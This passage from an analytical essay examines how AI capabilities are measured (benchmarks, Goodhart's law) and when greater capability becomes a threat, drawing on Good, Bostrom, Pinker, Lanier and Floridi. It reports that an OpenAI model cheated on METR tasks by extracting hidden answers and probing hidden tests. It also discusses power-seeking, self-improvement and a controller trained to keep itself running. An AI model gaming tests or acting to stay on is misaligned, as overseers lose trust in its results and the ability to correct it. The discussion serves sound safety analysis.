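An experimenter can also help a model by giving it part of the answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, distinguishes three measures of performance on a step that depends on earlier steps. Either the model does everything itself, or the experimenter supplies correct results for the earlier steps, or the experimenter supplies false ones. Suppose a model must read figures off a chart and add them up. If it fails alone but succeeds when given the right figures, it can add but can't read the chart. METR found something similar when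 it applied its method to tasks that require using a computer by sight. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on these tasks than on software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

### What it is to have a capacity

All these scores are only evidence about a capacity. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. By their definition, a model tries when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task, whether or not it has a will.

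One basic test of whether a model is trying to answer a question is to change the question in two ways. When a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", an experimenter can change 23 to 24, and the answer should change. The experimenter can also reword the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and the answer should stay the same. If the original prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would have given the right answer and then failed when 23 became 24. Its first answer would have been correct by coincidence and would not show whether it can add.

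Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead define a model as having a capability when its mean score over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above some baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly.

The two definitions give different results for a system that can succeed but usually gets bad prompts. Suppose a model translates contracts correctly 90% of the time when the prompt includes a worked example, and 10% of the time under each of nine other prompts. Its average is 18%, so if the baseline is 50%, it lacks the capability by the averaging definition. By Harding and Sharadin's definition it has the capability, as long as its successes come from translating and not from, say, copying an answer in the prompt.

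Balasubramanian and colleagues report a real case in which a small language model solved 8.0% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. They then took a pattern of internal activity associated with step-by-step reasoning from a larger model and added it to the small model's activity while it ran. This raised the score to 20.1% without retraining. They distinguish latent capabilities, which the right intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This distinction brings their account closer to Harding and Sharadin's. It is debatable, though, whether the altered system is still the same model. If it isn't, the experiment shows only that a small change to the original model can produce a more capable one.

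*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) gives another example, a model whose score on a reasoning benchmark fell by almost half after further training. Much of the drop came from a failure to stop writing rather than a loss of reasoning. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept going, because a fault in the training had prevented it from learning when to end. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25 to 66, higher than before the drop.

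Harding and Sharadin's definition makes it very hard to show that a capability is absent, because a model that fails on a hundred prompts might succeed on the next. They also admit that the definition has difficulty with a model trained so thoroughly that it never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One repair they consider is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model.

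The better definition depends on the purpose. A company whose customers write their own prompts should care about average performance. Someone who wants to know what a determined expert could get out of a system should care about performance under the best conditions. This second definition suits both arguments, because they are about what machines could do, but it makes fair comparisons with people harder. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best, so the people would need the same advantage, including practice, rest and a reason to make an effort.

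Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use a third definition, which applies to each problem separately. They call a model capable of solving a problem if it succeeds at least once in eight attempts on average, and incapable if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate that is statistically plausible after 128 straight failures. They show how a small gain in skill can move a model from incapable to capable. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the rate for each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 17%.

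The lower threshold depends on how many attempts someone can make. At a success rate of 0.24%, 128 attempts have about a 27% chance of including a success, and 2,000 attempts have a chance of more than 99%. A model classed as incapable can therefore do the job for someone who can make many attempts and easily recognise a success.

### Whether the test measures the capacity

Even a high and reliable score can come from something other than the capacity being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He might have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he might be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. They also give two real examples. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the two shared enough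 words. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

These are failures of construct validity. To judge whether a test has it, researchers check that the test appears to measure the capacity, and that its results agree with those of other tests of the same capacity and differ from those of tests of other capacities. The test should also resemble the conditions of actual use, which psychologists call ecological validity. If Kevin will judge Ming vases at work, a test with Yuan vases is informative only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

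METR's horizons are most open to doubt on ecological validity. Because a program must be able to grade the tasks, they tend to be well defined and require little background knowledge, whereas real work is often vague and depends on familiarity with a particular project. METR also notes that any task a program can grade can serve as a training environment. The machine may therefore have practised extensively on tasks very like those in the test, while the human testers attempted them without such practice.

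OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the difference is large. By its estimate, in October 2026 agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Opus 4.5, a model from about a year earlier, had a 50% chance of completing METR tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, as OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

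Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, and METR had warned against this in January. But OpenAI and METR use different tasks and judge success differently, so the gap between their results can't show how far off either measure is. OpenAI's success rates also rose between March and October, roughly doubling from 23% on the shorter tasks and nearly tripling from 13% on the longer ones.

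METR has since tried to widen its test with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed evaluations for METR's own researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A machine can therefore be better than most programmers at tasks with a test suite but worse than them at deciding what is worth testing.

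### Goodhart's law

A valid test can stop being valid because people use it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities rely on them for control. In its general form, Goodhart's law is that a proxy stops being a good measure of its target when somebody optimises the proxy hard enough.

When an engineer picks the program with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the program's skill. Suppose each score is the program's real skill plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 programs will on average score about 2.2 above the mean, of which 1.1 is skill and 1.1 is luck. The best of 1,000 will score about 4.6 above the mean, of which 2.3 is skill and 2.3 is luck. The program picked from 1,000 is more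 skilled on average, but its score overstates its skill by about twice as much.

The harsher version requires an error that can grow much larger than skill. If a bug in the scoring program awards full marks to anyone who finds it, a search for high scores will eventually find the bug, and after that the score no longer measures skill. METR (2026) saw this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on its software tasks. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post, which if anything makes the unflattering finding more credible.

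As a result, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the tester drops the 20 tasks it cheated on. Each method is defensible for some purpose. Someone who wants a working program should count cheating as failure, while someone studying how well the model finds holes in software might count it as success at a different task.

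People respond to targets in the same way, for example when they are coached for an exam. But a training run can make millions of attempts against one scorer, so the machine may mainly learn to exploit a weakness that no human candidate would come across.

### Skill at a task and general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the original ARC benchmark, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. In the extreme case, a program could store the right response to every situation that will ever come up. It would perform perfectly without understanding anything, and it would have no response to a situation it hadn't stored.

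Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it has met. Suppose a person reaches a certain level at a game after 50 hours and a machine reaches the same level after the equivalent of 45,000 years, roughly how much practice OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had. By Chollet's measure, the person is far more intelligent, unless they started with much more relevant knowledge.

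Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make skill hard to acquire through practice. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples using only basic notions such as objects and counting. Even so, Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that language models did significantly better on ARC when researchers changed how the software divided the input into units. Chollet's argument also applies to his own benchmarks. If developers train a model on enough games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3, a high score may reflect that training. The 99.9% score would then be good evidence of skill at such games but weaker evidence of general intelligence.

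This objection is sound against inferring general intelligence from beaten benchmarks, but it doesn't refute the first argument. That argument doesn't depend on whether the skill came from insight or from a huge amount of practice, or on whether the machine can do anything else. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays gains nothing if the program can also learn chess quickly. The same is true of harm. A person who falls for a fraudulent message loses just as much money if the program that wrote it learned from a billion examples and can do nothing else.

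Narrow skill gained through extensive training is most fragile when the task changes. When OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 program, the program won more than 99% of the games, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly. A program that breaks into computers may likewise lose its advantage once defenders change their methods, unless its makers can retrain it quickly. Narrow skill is most effective against targets that change slowly or that are so numerous that some are always out of date.

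The standard of reliability may also be lower for harm. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful capability such as producing hate speech, a model's success in a single situation may be cause for concern. A surgical robot that succeeded in one of fifty operations would be worthless, but a burglar could still use a tool that opened one lock in fifty by trying it on many doors.

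## When a greater capacity becomes a threat

A tool that opens one lock in fifty is dangerous in the hands of a burglar on a street of unguarded houses. It does little harm in a drawer, or on a street where every house has an alarm. A machine that exceeds people at some capacity C is no different. Getting from "this machine exceeds people at C" to "this machine is a threat" takes four more premises:

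1. Using C can cause serious harm.
2. Some person, or the machine itself, is disposed to use C in a way that causes that harm.
3. Whoever has that disposition also has the means to act, such as money, equipment or a network connection.
4. Defences fail to stop the harm or contain it.

None of the four premises refers to exceeding people. Greater skill matters mostly to the premise about defences, because people usually design defences with human opponents in mind. For example, a bank that phones customers to confirm large transfers assumes that no fraudster can keep up convincing stories with thousands of customers at once, but a machine might be able to.

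All four must also hold for the same machine at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* analyses catastrophes as chains of events and warns that evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the whole chain. A laboratory may find that a model can break into computers, and the police may know of criminals who would like to, but those criminals may not be able to get hold of the model.

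### Singer's formula and what it leaves out

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer wrote down a formula for how dangerous one state appears to another:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, identifies this as the apparent source of the defence analysts' adage that threat is capability times intent. If either factor is zero, so is the threat. For example, if each factor is scored from 0 to 10, a rival with 8 for capability and 5 for intent scores 40, while an ally with the same weapons and no hostile intent scores 0. So the formula at least does not treat capability alone as a threat.

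The adage drops "perceived" and "estimated" from Singer's formula, which describes what officials believe. A government that estimates its neighbour's intent at zero will feel no threat, but it may still be in danger, either because it has misjudged the neighbour or because the danger doesn't depend on intent.

Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat disappeared because the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent, not because anyone removed the capability. Yet in January 1995 Russian officers briefly took a research rocket launched from Norway for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Neither side wanted a war, but the remaining missiles could still have started one. Greenhough compares Singer's formula with another that defines risk as the probability of an event times its impact. The second formula fits accidents better because it has no term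 for intent and so can cover a harmful event whatever the cause.

Harm can also be a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A standard example is a machine whose only goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and which floods a town because its goal doesn't take the people there into account. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggests in Scientific American that a program built to maximise investment returns at all costs might bet on the industries a war would affect and then trigger the war. Neither machine has the goal of hurting anyone, and Koch's does not need to be especially intelligent.

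In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that such stories are self-refuting. They require engineers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant at physics but too stupid to grasp what people meant. In his view, intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

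This reply works well against the wilder stories, such as the one about a machine that turns the whole reachable universe into paper clips, but less well against the dam example. A machine can balance only the goals it has, so if the town's safety isn't one of them, getting better at balancing won't add it. The dam controller needn't be all-powerful either. It could be an ordinary program that passes every test its engineers think of and then faces a flood none of them imagined.

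*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a slower route to harm that needs no single disaster. People hand over more and more important decisions to machines, institutions come to depend on the arrangement, and eventually people can't realistically take the decisions back. According to the paper, delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the machines.

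Because of these cases, the second premise refers to a disposition to use the capacity harmfully rather than an intent to harm. Singer's formula also has no separate terms for means or defences, although his proposal concerned the means. He wanted states to transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations instead of dismantling them. The generals would have been as skilled and hostile as before, but they would not have had weapons at hand.

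### Five machines that exceed people

The table applies the four premises to five machines, each of which exceeds people at something. The last two are hypothetical here.

| Machine | Can its skill do serious harm? | Is anyone disposed to use it that way? | Are the means at hand? | Are defences weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Only as a small part of some larger plan | A few users | It can only display numbers | Hardly matters |
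| Chess engine | No | Hardly matters | It can only make moves | Hardly matters |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Rarely, but accidents need no intent | Yes, a heavy moving vehicle | Depends on testing and on software security |
| Expert-beating persuader | Yes | Yes, fraudsters for example | Yes, wherever it can send messages | Often |
| Expert-beating designer of AI systems | Yes, through what it designs | Depends on who directs it | Only with enough computers and money | Nobody knows yet |

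Even a calculator's capacity for arithmetic can contribute to killing. The United States Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate firing tables for artillery. But an army also needs guns, shells and crews, so banning calculators would be a poor way to prevent wars.

Self-driving cars that drive better than any human could reduce average road deaths and still add a small risk of a disaster. In a hypothetical example, human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and the fleet of self-driving cars that replaces them kills 20. But all the cars run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update kills 5,000 people before anyone can withdraw it. The fleet then kills an average of 70 people a year (20 + 0.01 × 5,000), which is still fewer than the human drivers killed, but in one year out of a hundred it kills about fifty times as many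 as they did.

Machines that share driving software can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. A region might reasonably accept this risk and spend some of what it saves on checking software updates. The example shows that a machine can exceed people at a capacity and reduce the average harm they suffer, yet still pose a new threat to them.

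Someone who broke into the fleet's software could do worse on purpose. The cars' capacity would be unchanged, but the threat would be greater because a person with different aims controlled them.

The persuader meets the premises more easily. Fraudsters already exist and pay for help, and they need no equipment beyond a message. People developed the ordinary defences, such as suspicion, a second opinion from a friend and laws against fraud, to deal with human persuaders. But the same system could persuade people to give up smoking, and a careful owner might use it only for that. Persuasion can also supply the means for other harms, since a machine that can't open a door may be able to persuade somebody to open it.

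The machine that designs AI systems differs from the others because it does no harm directly. What it can do depends on the machines it designs, and these might have any capacity.

### The argument from general capacity

Turing worried about machines' general skill as early as 1951, in his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly, partly because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, but did not explain what would lead them to do so.

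The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism for the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

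Later writers often cite the passage as a warning, but Good was keen to build the machine. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

Whether design by machines leads to an explosion depends on how long each generation takes. For illustration, let the first machine need 12 months to design its successor. If each successor needs half as long as its predecessor, the design times are 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and the total never passes 24 months, however many generations follow. But better designers may also face harder problems. If the two effects cancel, every generation takes 12 months, and ten generations take ten years. In general, when the first design takes time t and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total for endless generations is

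T = t / (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Good's definition does not determine r, but r could not stay below 1 forever, because factories need time to make chips and experiments need time to run. Pinker similarly argues that an intelligent system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the pace of physical events. Even so, a few quick generations might be enough to leave people well behind.

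Good's definition has another gap, because it compares the machine with any one person, while large organisations design modern AI systems. A machine that outdid each employee might still design AI more slowly than the whole organisation until someone could afford to run many copies of it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six skills that would be especially useful to a machine seeking power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. These skills help to establish the premises about means and defences. A machine that had them but no money or body could earn money, hire or persuade people to act for it, and invent equipment that nobody has prepared for. A machine that was very good at improving its own intelligence could use that skill to gain the other five.

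Bostrom supports the remaining premise, about disposition, by arguing that a machine with almost any goal has some reason to gather resources and stay in operation, since both make the goal easier to reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that this is possible, depending on the system and its constraints, but rejects the conclusion that every capable AI must seek power.

In his Scientific American review of Bostrom's book, Koch takes the basic theory seriously but finds some of its assumptions absurd, such as that any superintelligence worthy of the name could prevent natural pandemics and asteroid impacts and spread throughout the universe. His complaint is fair, because "general intelligence" can easily come to mean the ability to do anything, and then the premises about means and defences seem to need no evidence.

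### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, disputes the premise about disposition. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that it doesn't include the goals: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." People have both intelligence and a taste for domination because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers who build an intelligent machine have no reason to add that taste. He finds it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine an AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or rule the world.

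Another contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind when people switch them off.

Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate, and Bostrom agrees that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. But by the same reasoning, intelligence doesn't imply goodwill. A machine can also act to stay on without minding being off. If engineers score the dam controller by the number of hours it keeps the water level steady, it scores nothing while it is off. Training on that score would favour any action that keeps the machine running, just as Michie's matchboxes came to produce winning moves more often without wanting to win. This happens only if some of the machine's actions affect whether it stays on, which designers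 can often prevent.

People can also supply the disposition, and Poundstone (2015), in *Can Submarines Swim?*, expects some to give machines a will of their own on purpose. He notes that companies such as Honda and Sony have spent heavily on cute robots with no concrete value beyond publicity, and he expects the technology to become cheap enough for hobbyists and hackers. This is a guess about people's tastes, but not an outlandish one. A hobbyist's wilful machine might still be too weak to do much damage.

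A person who wants to do harm can still use a machine that has no will of its own. Pinker replies that an evil genius would need both a thirst for mass murder and technical brilliance, would have to recruit and manage a competent team that kept perfect secrecy, and would then have to survive detection, betrayal, blunders and bad luck. The chance of all this happening is small because the probabilities multiply.

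Multiplying these probabilities shows where the reply can be challenged. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, one in a thousand has the necessary brilliance, one plotter in ten assembles a reliable team, and one plot in ten escapes detection. Among a billion people, a thousand would have the motive, and one of them would also have the brilliance. That person would have a 1% chance of assembling a team and escaping detection.

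If a machine supplies the brilliance and does the team's work, all thousand can make an attempt, and a hundred escape detection. The expected number of undetected plots rises from 0.01 to 100, although nobody has become more malevolent.

The real increase would probably be much smaller. A thousand attempts would alert the police, the company running the machine could refuse to serve the plotters, and many plots would fail for lack of materials. But Pinker's chain is reassuring largely because brilliance and loyal helpers are rare, and a machine that exceeds people at the relevant work could make both common. His reply therefore assumes that the second argument is false, or at least that plotters cannot get such machines.

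He also wrote in 2015 that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away" and that people would have plenty of time to correct mistakes. In the later essay he said that existing systems could solve only problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That is out of date, because models now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person several hours.

Pinker's point about safety has held up better. He reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This method suits self-driving cars, whose accidents are frequent enough to study and small enough to survive. It works poorly for very rare, very large failures, because the first recorded accident may be the disaster itself. It also works less well against attackers, who change their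 methods when defences improve.

### What the machine can reach

Pinker also argues that a machine with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already centred his argument on connection to the physical world. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagines that someone works out how to print cheap drones that fly around and kill people. In one version, teenagers or terrorists make so many that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, an AI system takes over the printers and does the same.

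Lanier thinks it makes no difference which version comes true, because the problem comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Even a random process could be dangerous if it controlled enough drones. He concludes that worrying about the algorithm distracts people from the harder political question of how a society can stop anyone from using such devices to do harm.

His argument is a useful reminder that the most intelligent machine isn't necessarily the most dangerous. One of Koch's examples is a narrow military AI connected to nuclear missiles, which launches a first strike because it calculates that more of its own country's citizens would die if it waited. A far more intelligent system that can only display text to a cautious user is probably safer. Lanier's policy also works against both human and machine attackers, and governments already follow it when they restrict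 the sale of explosives.

But the two versions of his story differ in important ways. Teenagers and terrorists need sleep, quarrel with each other and fear prison, and the police can question the ones they catch. A program has none of these weaknesses, though it has others, such as needing working computers. Good control also matters most when there are few drones. A hundred thousand drones flying at random would kill many people, but ten would probably hit nobody unless something guided them well.

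Some harmful capacities also need no special actuator. A system that is good at persuasion can act through the people it persuades, and one that is good at breaking into computers can act through those already online. To apply Lanier's policy to such systems, a government would have to restrict access to messaging and the internet, which almost everyone uses for legitimate purposes. A system that excelled at technological research might design new actuators faster than regulators could list them.

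Companies are taking machines out of Pinker's vat by giving AI agents access to web browsers, files and payment systems. They do this because an agent that can act is more useful than one that can only give advice, so the machine doesn't have to trick anybody into it. Pinker is right that a machine would need far more cooperation than this to take over the world, including control of the factories that make processors, but it would not need that much to empty a few thousand bank accounts.

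### Harm from machines that fall short of people

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares what AI systems can do with what people can do to control them, rather than with what people can do themselves. It writes the difference as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt them. The paper admits that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand. It also notes that a growing gap needn't mean inadequate control, because there may have been a wide margin of safety to begin with. But the comparison makes it easier to see how a machine well below the human level could be dangerous, if nobody can keep track of what all its copies are doing.

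In spear phishing, volume can make up for poor skill. A hypothetical expert fraudster who writes 20 tailored messages a day and fools 5% of recipients gets one victim a day. A program that sends a million messages a day and fools only 0.1% of recipients gets 1,000, although each of its messages is one-fiftieth as likely to succeed.

The expected number of victims is

V = n × p × (1 − d),

where n is the number of messages, p is the chance that a delivered message succeeds, and d is the share of messages that filters block.

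| | Messages a day (n) | Success rate (p) | Share blocked (d) | Victims a day (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 | 5% | 0% | 1 |
| Program, no filter | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Program, good filter | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 10 |
| Program, excellent filter | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 |

A filter has to stop 999 of every 1,000 messages to reduce the bad program's damage to that of the one expert. Cost may matter even more than skill. If the expert's day is worth $300 and the program's messages cost a tenth of a cent each, defrauding each victim costs $300 with the expert and $1 with the unfiltered program. Cheap fraud is worth attempting against people with too little money to interest an expert.

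Many attempts make up for poor skill only when small harms add up and failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. Mass fraud mostly meets these conditions, although filters improve as they catch more messages. A raid on one well-guarded target doesn't, because the first clumsy attempt may alert the guards and make ten thousand more useless. When a target's defences already stop almost every human attacker, a machine may be a threat only if it is more skilled than people.

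## Whether a capacity for harm can be defined

An engineer could train a fraud program to cheat more people per day, using the number cheated as its score. Many harms can't be counted so easily. People use "harmful capacity" to mean three different things, and whether anyone can specify a capacity for these harms depends partly on which one they mean.

Some skills are defined by the harm they cause. A fraudster succeeds only when somebody loses money. Other skills are dual use. A locksmith and a burglar both succeed when the lock opens, so they would get the same mark on a lock-picking exam. "Harmful" can also describe a person's character. A cruel person wants others to suffer, even if he is too timid or clumsy to hurt anyone.

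A dual-use skill is the easiest to specify because the test doesn't have to mention harm. For example, a machine that could open locks better than people would have a burglar's main technical skill. A skill with a harmful result also needs a measure of the harm, which is simple for stolen money and difficult for humiliation. A vicious character is a propensity rather than a capacity, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to exceed people at it. One logician nevertheless set out to define such a character for a computer.

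### Bringsjord's definition and the character E

Selmer Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, wanted to give a machine the concept of pure evil. In a lecture abstract on the website of his RAIR Lab, he explained that computers, as of 2009, could not cope with ordinary English, so the machine needed a formal definition. Scientific American's *Are You Evil?* reports his conditions. A truly evil person:

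1. plans a morally wrong action without prompting from anyone else, whether or not the plan succeeds;
2. tries to carry it out in the hope of causing others considerable harm; and
3. has reasons that, if the person were willing to analyse them, would either prove incoherent or show that the person knew the action was wrong and regarded the harm as good.

Bringsjord's main source was the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck, whose *People of the Lie* (1983) is about people Peck considered clinically evil. Bringsjord also used work by Joel Feinberg, Erich Fromm and J. Angelo Corlett. His interest was partly literary. Jill Walker Rettberg, who heard him speak at her university department, noted that he wanted to simulate an evil character because so many stories contain one.

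In earlier work with David Ferrucci, Selmer Bringsjord formalised betrayal for Brutus, a program that generates stories about it. Grand Text Auto (2008) describes the definition. One character has a goal, and another promises to support it. The first believes the promise, but the second is lying and plans to thwart the goal. Checking whether a betrayal has taken place is trivial inside the program, because every belief and plan is written in code, but outside it someone would have to find out what the second person really intended.

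E, the evil character, dates from 2005. That November, a EUROSIS conference programme listed a paper on E by Bringsjord and five colleagues (EUROSIS, 2005). At first E was a program that answered questions in a way that fitted the definition. The team started with E's name, age and sex, then moved on to its beliefs and motives. Later they gave it a virtual world and the body of a youngish man with dark stubble.

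There the researchers staged a scripted interview based on a case from Peck's book, in which parents gave a boy the gun that his older brother had used to kill himself. They programmed E to believe that it, not the parents, had given the boy the gun, and asked it why. E argued that the boy wanted a gun, E had one, and so E gave it to him.

E's answer is chilling because it ignores the brother's death, but it's not clear that it meets Bringsjord's third condition. The reasoning it gives is coherent, and nothing in it treats the boy's suffering as good. E would qualify only if ignoring the death counts as incoherence, or if the rest of its programming supplied a wish to harm. Bringsjord himself wrote that he intended E and a second character, Arnie, to "possibly instantiate" the definition.

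Even if E fit the definition perfectly, that would show little about whether it is dangerous. E has plans and hopes only in the sense that programmers wrote some down for it, much as a Monopoly player can be bankrupt under the rules without owing anyone real money. The conditions also leave out skill. Since the plan need not succeed, an incompetent poisoner can be as evil as an accomplished one. And because a person either meets the conditions or doesn't, a machine can't score higher than a person who meets them.

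Bringsjord said he would not release E, even into a virtual world, without built-in ethics like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. If such rules stopped E from ever trying to cause harm, it would fail the definition's second condition and no longer be evil, but if they only stopped its attempts from succeeding, it would still be evil.

Language models have since removed the obstacle that made Bringsjord turn to logic. *Character-R1* (2026), a paper on training role-playing models with rewards that a program can check, includes a sample conversation with a birthday cake that claims to be a villain. The cake says it wants to bring people "pain and disaster" and loves to see them suffer. It fits Bringsjord's third condition better than E's answer about the gun does, but it is harmless. Training of this kind can make a model better at portraying a villain,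 a skill useful both to a novelist and to someone who writes threatening letters.

Character can also be given a rough scale. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) calls an agent "n-virtuous" if at least n agents regard it as an exemplar. Similarly, an agent could be called n-vicious if at least n people regarded it as a villain. A machine could then exceed every human in vice if more people saw it as a villain. But n measures reputation, so a harmless person who is widely disliked might score higher than a murderer whom nobody suspects.

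### Evil without a mind or an intention

In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) argue that the traditional division of evil into moral and natural is incomplete. Moral evil comes from responsible people, and natural evil comes from things like earthquakes. They add "artificial evil", which artificial agents produce. In their example, a patient monitor restarts in the middle of an operation because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use. This puts the patient in greater danger, though nobody wanted that to happen.

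They define an evil action as one or more "messages" from an agent that damage, or can damage, the recipient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. A message is any action by which one thing changes the state of another. The agent needs no mind or intention, and the recipient needn't be alive, so under this definition a virus that corrupts a database does evil to the database.

One objection is that artificial evil is just human evil. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution and traffic, which depend directly on what people do. But they compare the maker of a program that runs by itself to a parent, who is not normally responsible for everything a child does. The comparison fails for a machine built to do harm, because its maker chooses its objective and a parent can't choose a child's. Still, this dispute is about who deserves the blame, which doesn't change the damage done.

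To compare evil actions, the two use the word "entropy", which in physics refers roughly to disorder. In their earlier *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics* (1999), it means an ordering of the possible states of a computer system from better to worse. Write x ≤ x′ when state x′ is at least as bad as state x. An action A takes the system from some state x to a state x′, and Floridi and Sanders define:

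- A is good if x′ ≤ x for every possible starting state and outcome.
- A is evil if x ≤ x′ for at least one starting state and outcome.
- A₁ is more evil than A₀ if, from every starting state, A₁ leads to a state at least as bad as the one A₀ leads to.

The second definition needs a small correction. Every state is at least as bad as itself, so a program that does nothing would be both good and evil. The 2001 paper avoids this by requiring the later state to be worse than the earlier one.

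Suppose, for example, that an office ranks the states of its computer by how many useful files are missing. A virus that deletes three useful files is evil, and one that deletes five wherever the first deletes three is more evil. But many pairs of viruses can't be ranked. If one virus destroys only photographs and another only accounts, the first does more damage on a photographer's computer and the second on a bookkeeper's, so neither is more evil than the other.

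Floridi and Sanders intentionally define evil so that a single bad case is enough to make an action evil. By that standard the ordinary delete command is evil, since somebody could use it on a useful file. The definition is far too harsh as an account of evil, but it is about right as an account of a harmful capacity, because it identifies what can do damage and leaves open whether anyone will use it that way.

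Somebody must decide which states are worse before the mathematics can begin. Floridi and Sanders admit this. They note that a person who is a valid recipient of an email in one situation is an eavesdropper in another, and that without a prior view of good and bad, their notion of entropy is "in danger of becoming circular". *Good* (2017), a critique of Floridi, calls it simplistic to judge good and evil merely by the amount of entropy. That criticism would be fair if entropy meant physical disorder, but it is weaker against an ordering that people choose for themselves. However, because people choose the ordering, the term "entropy" adds very little to the word "worse".

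### The objection that evil depends on context

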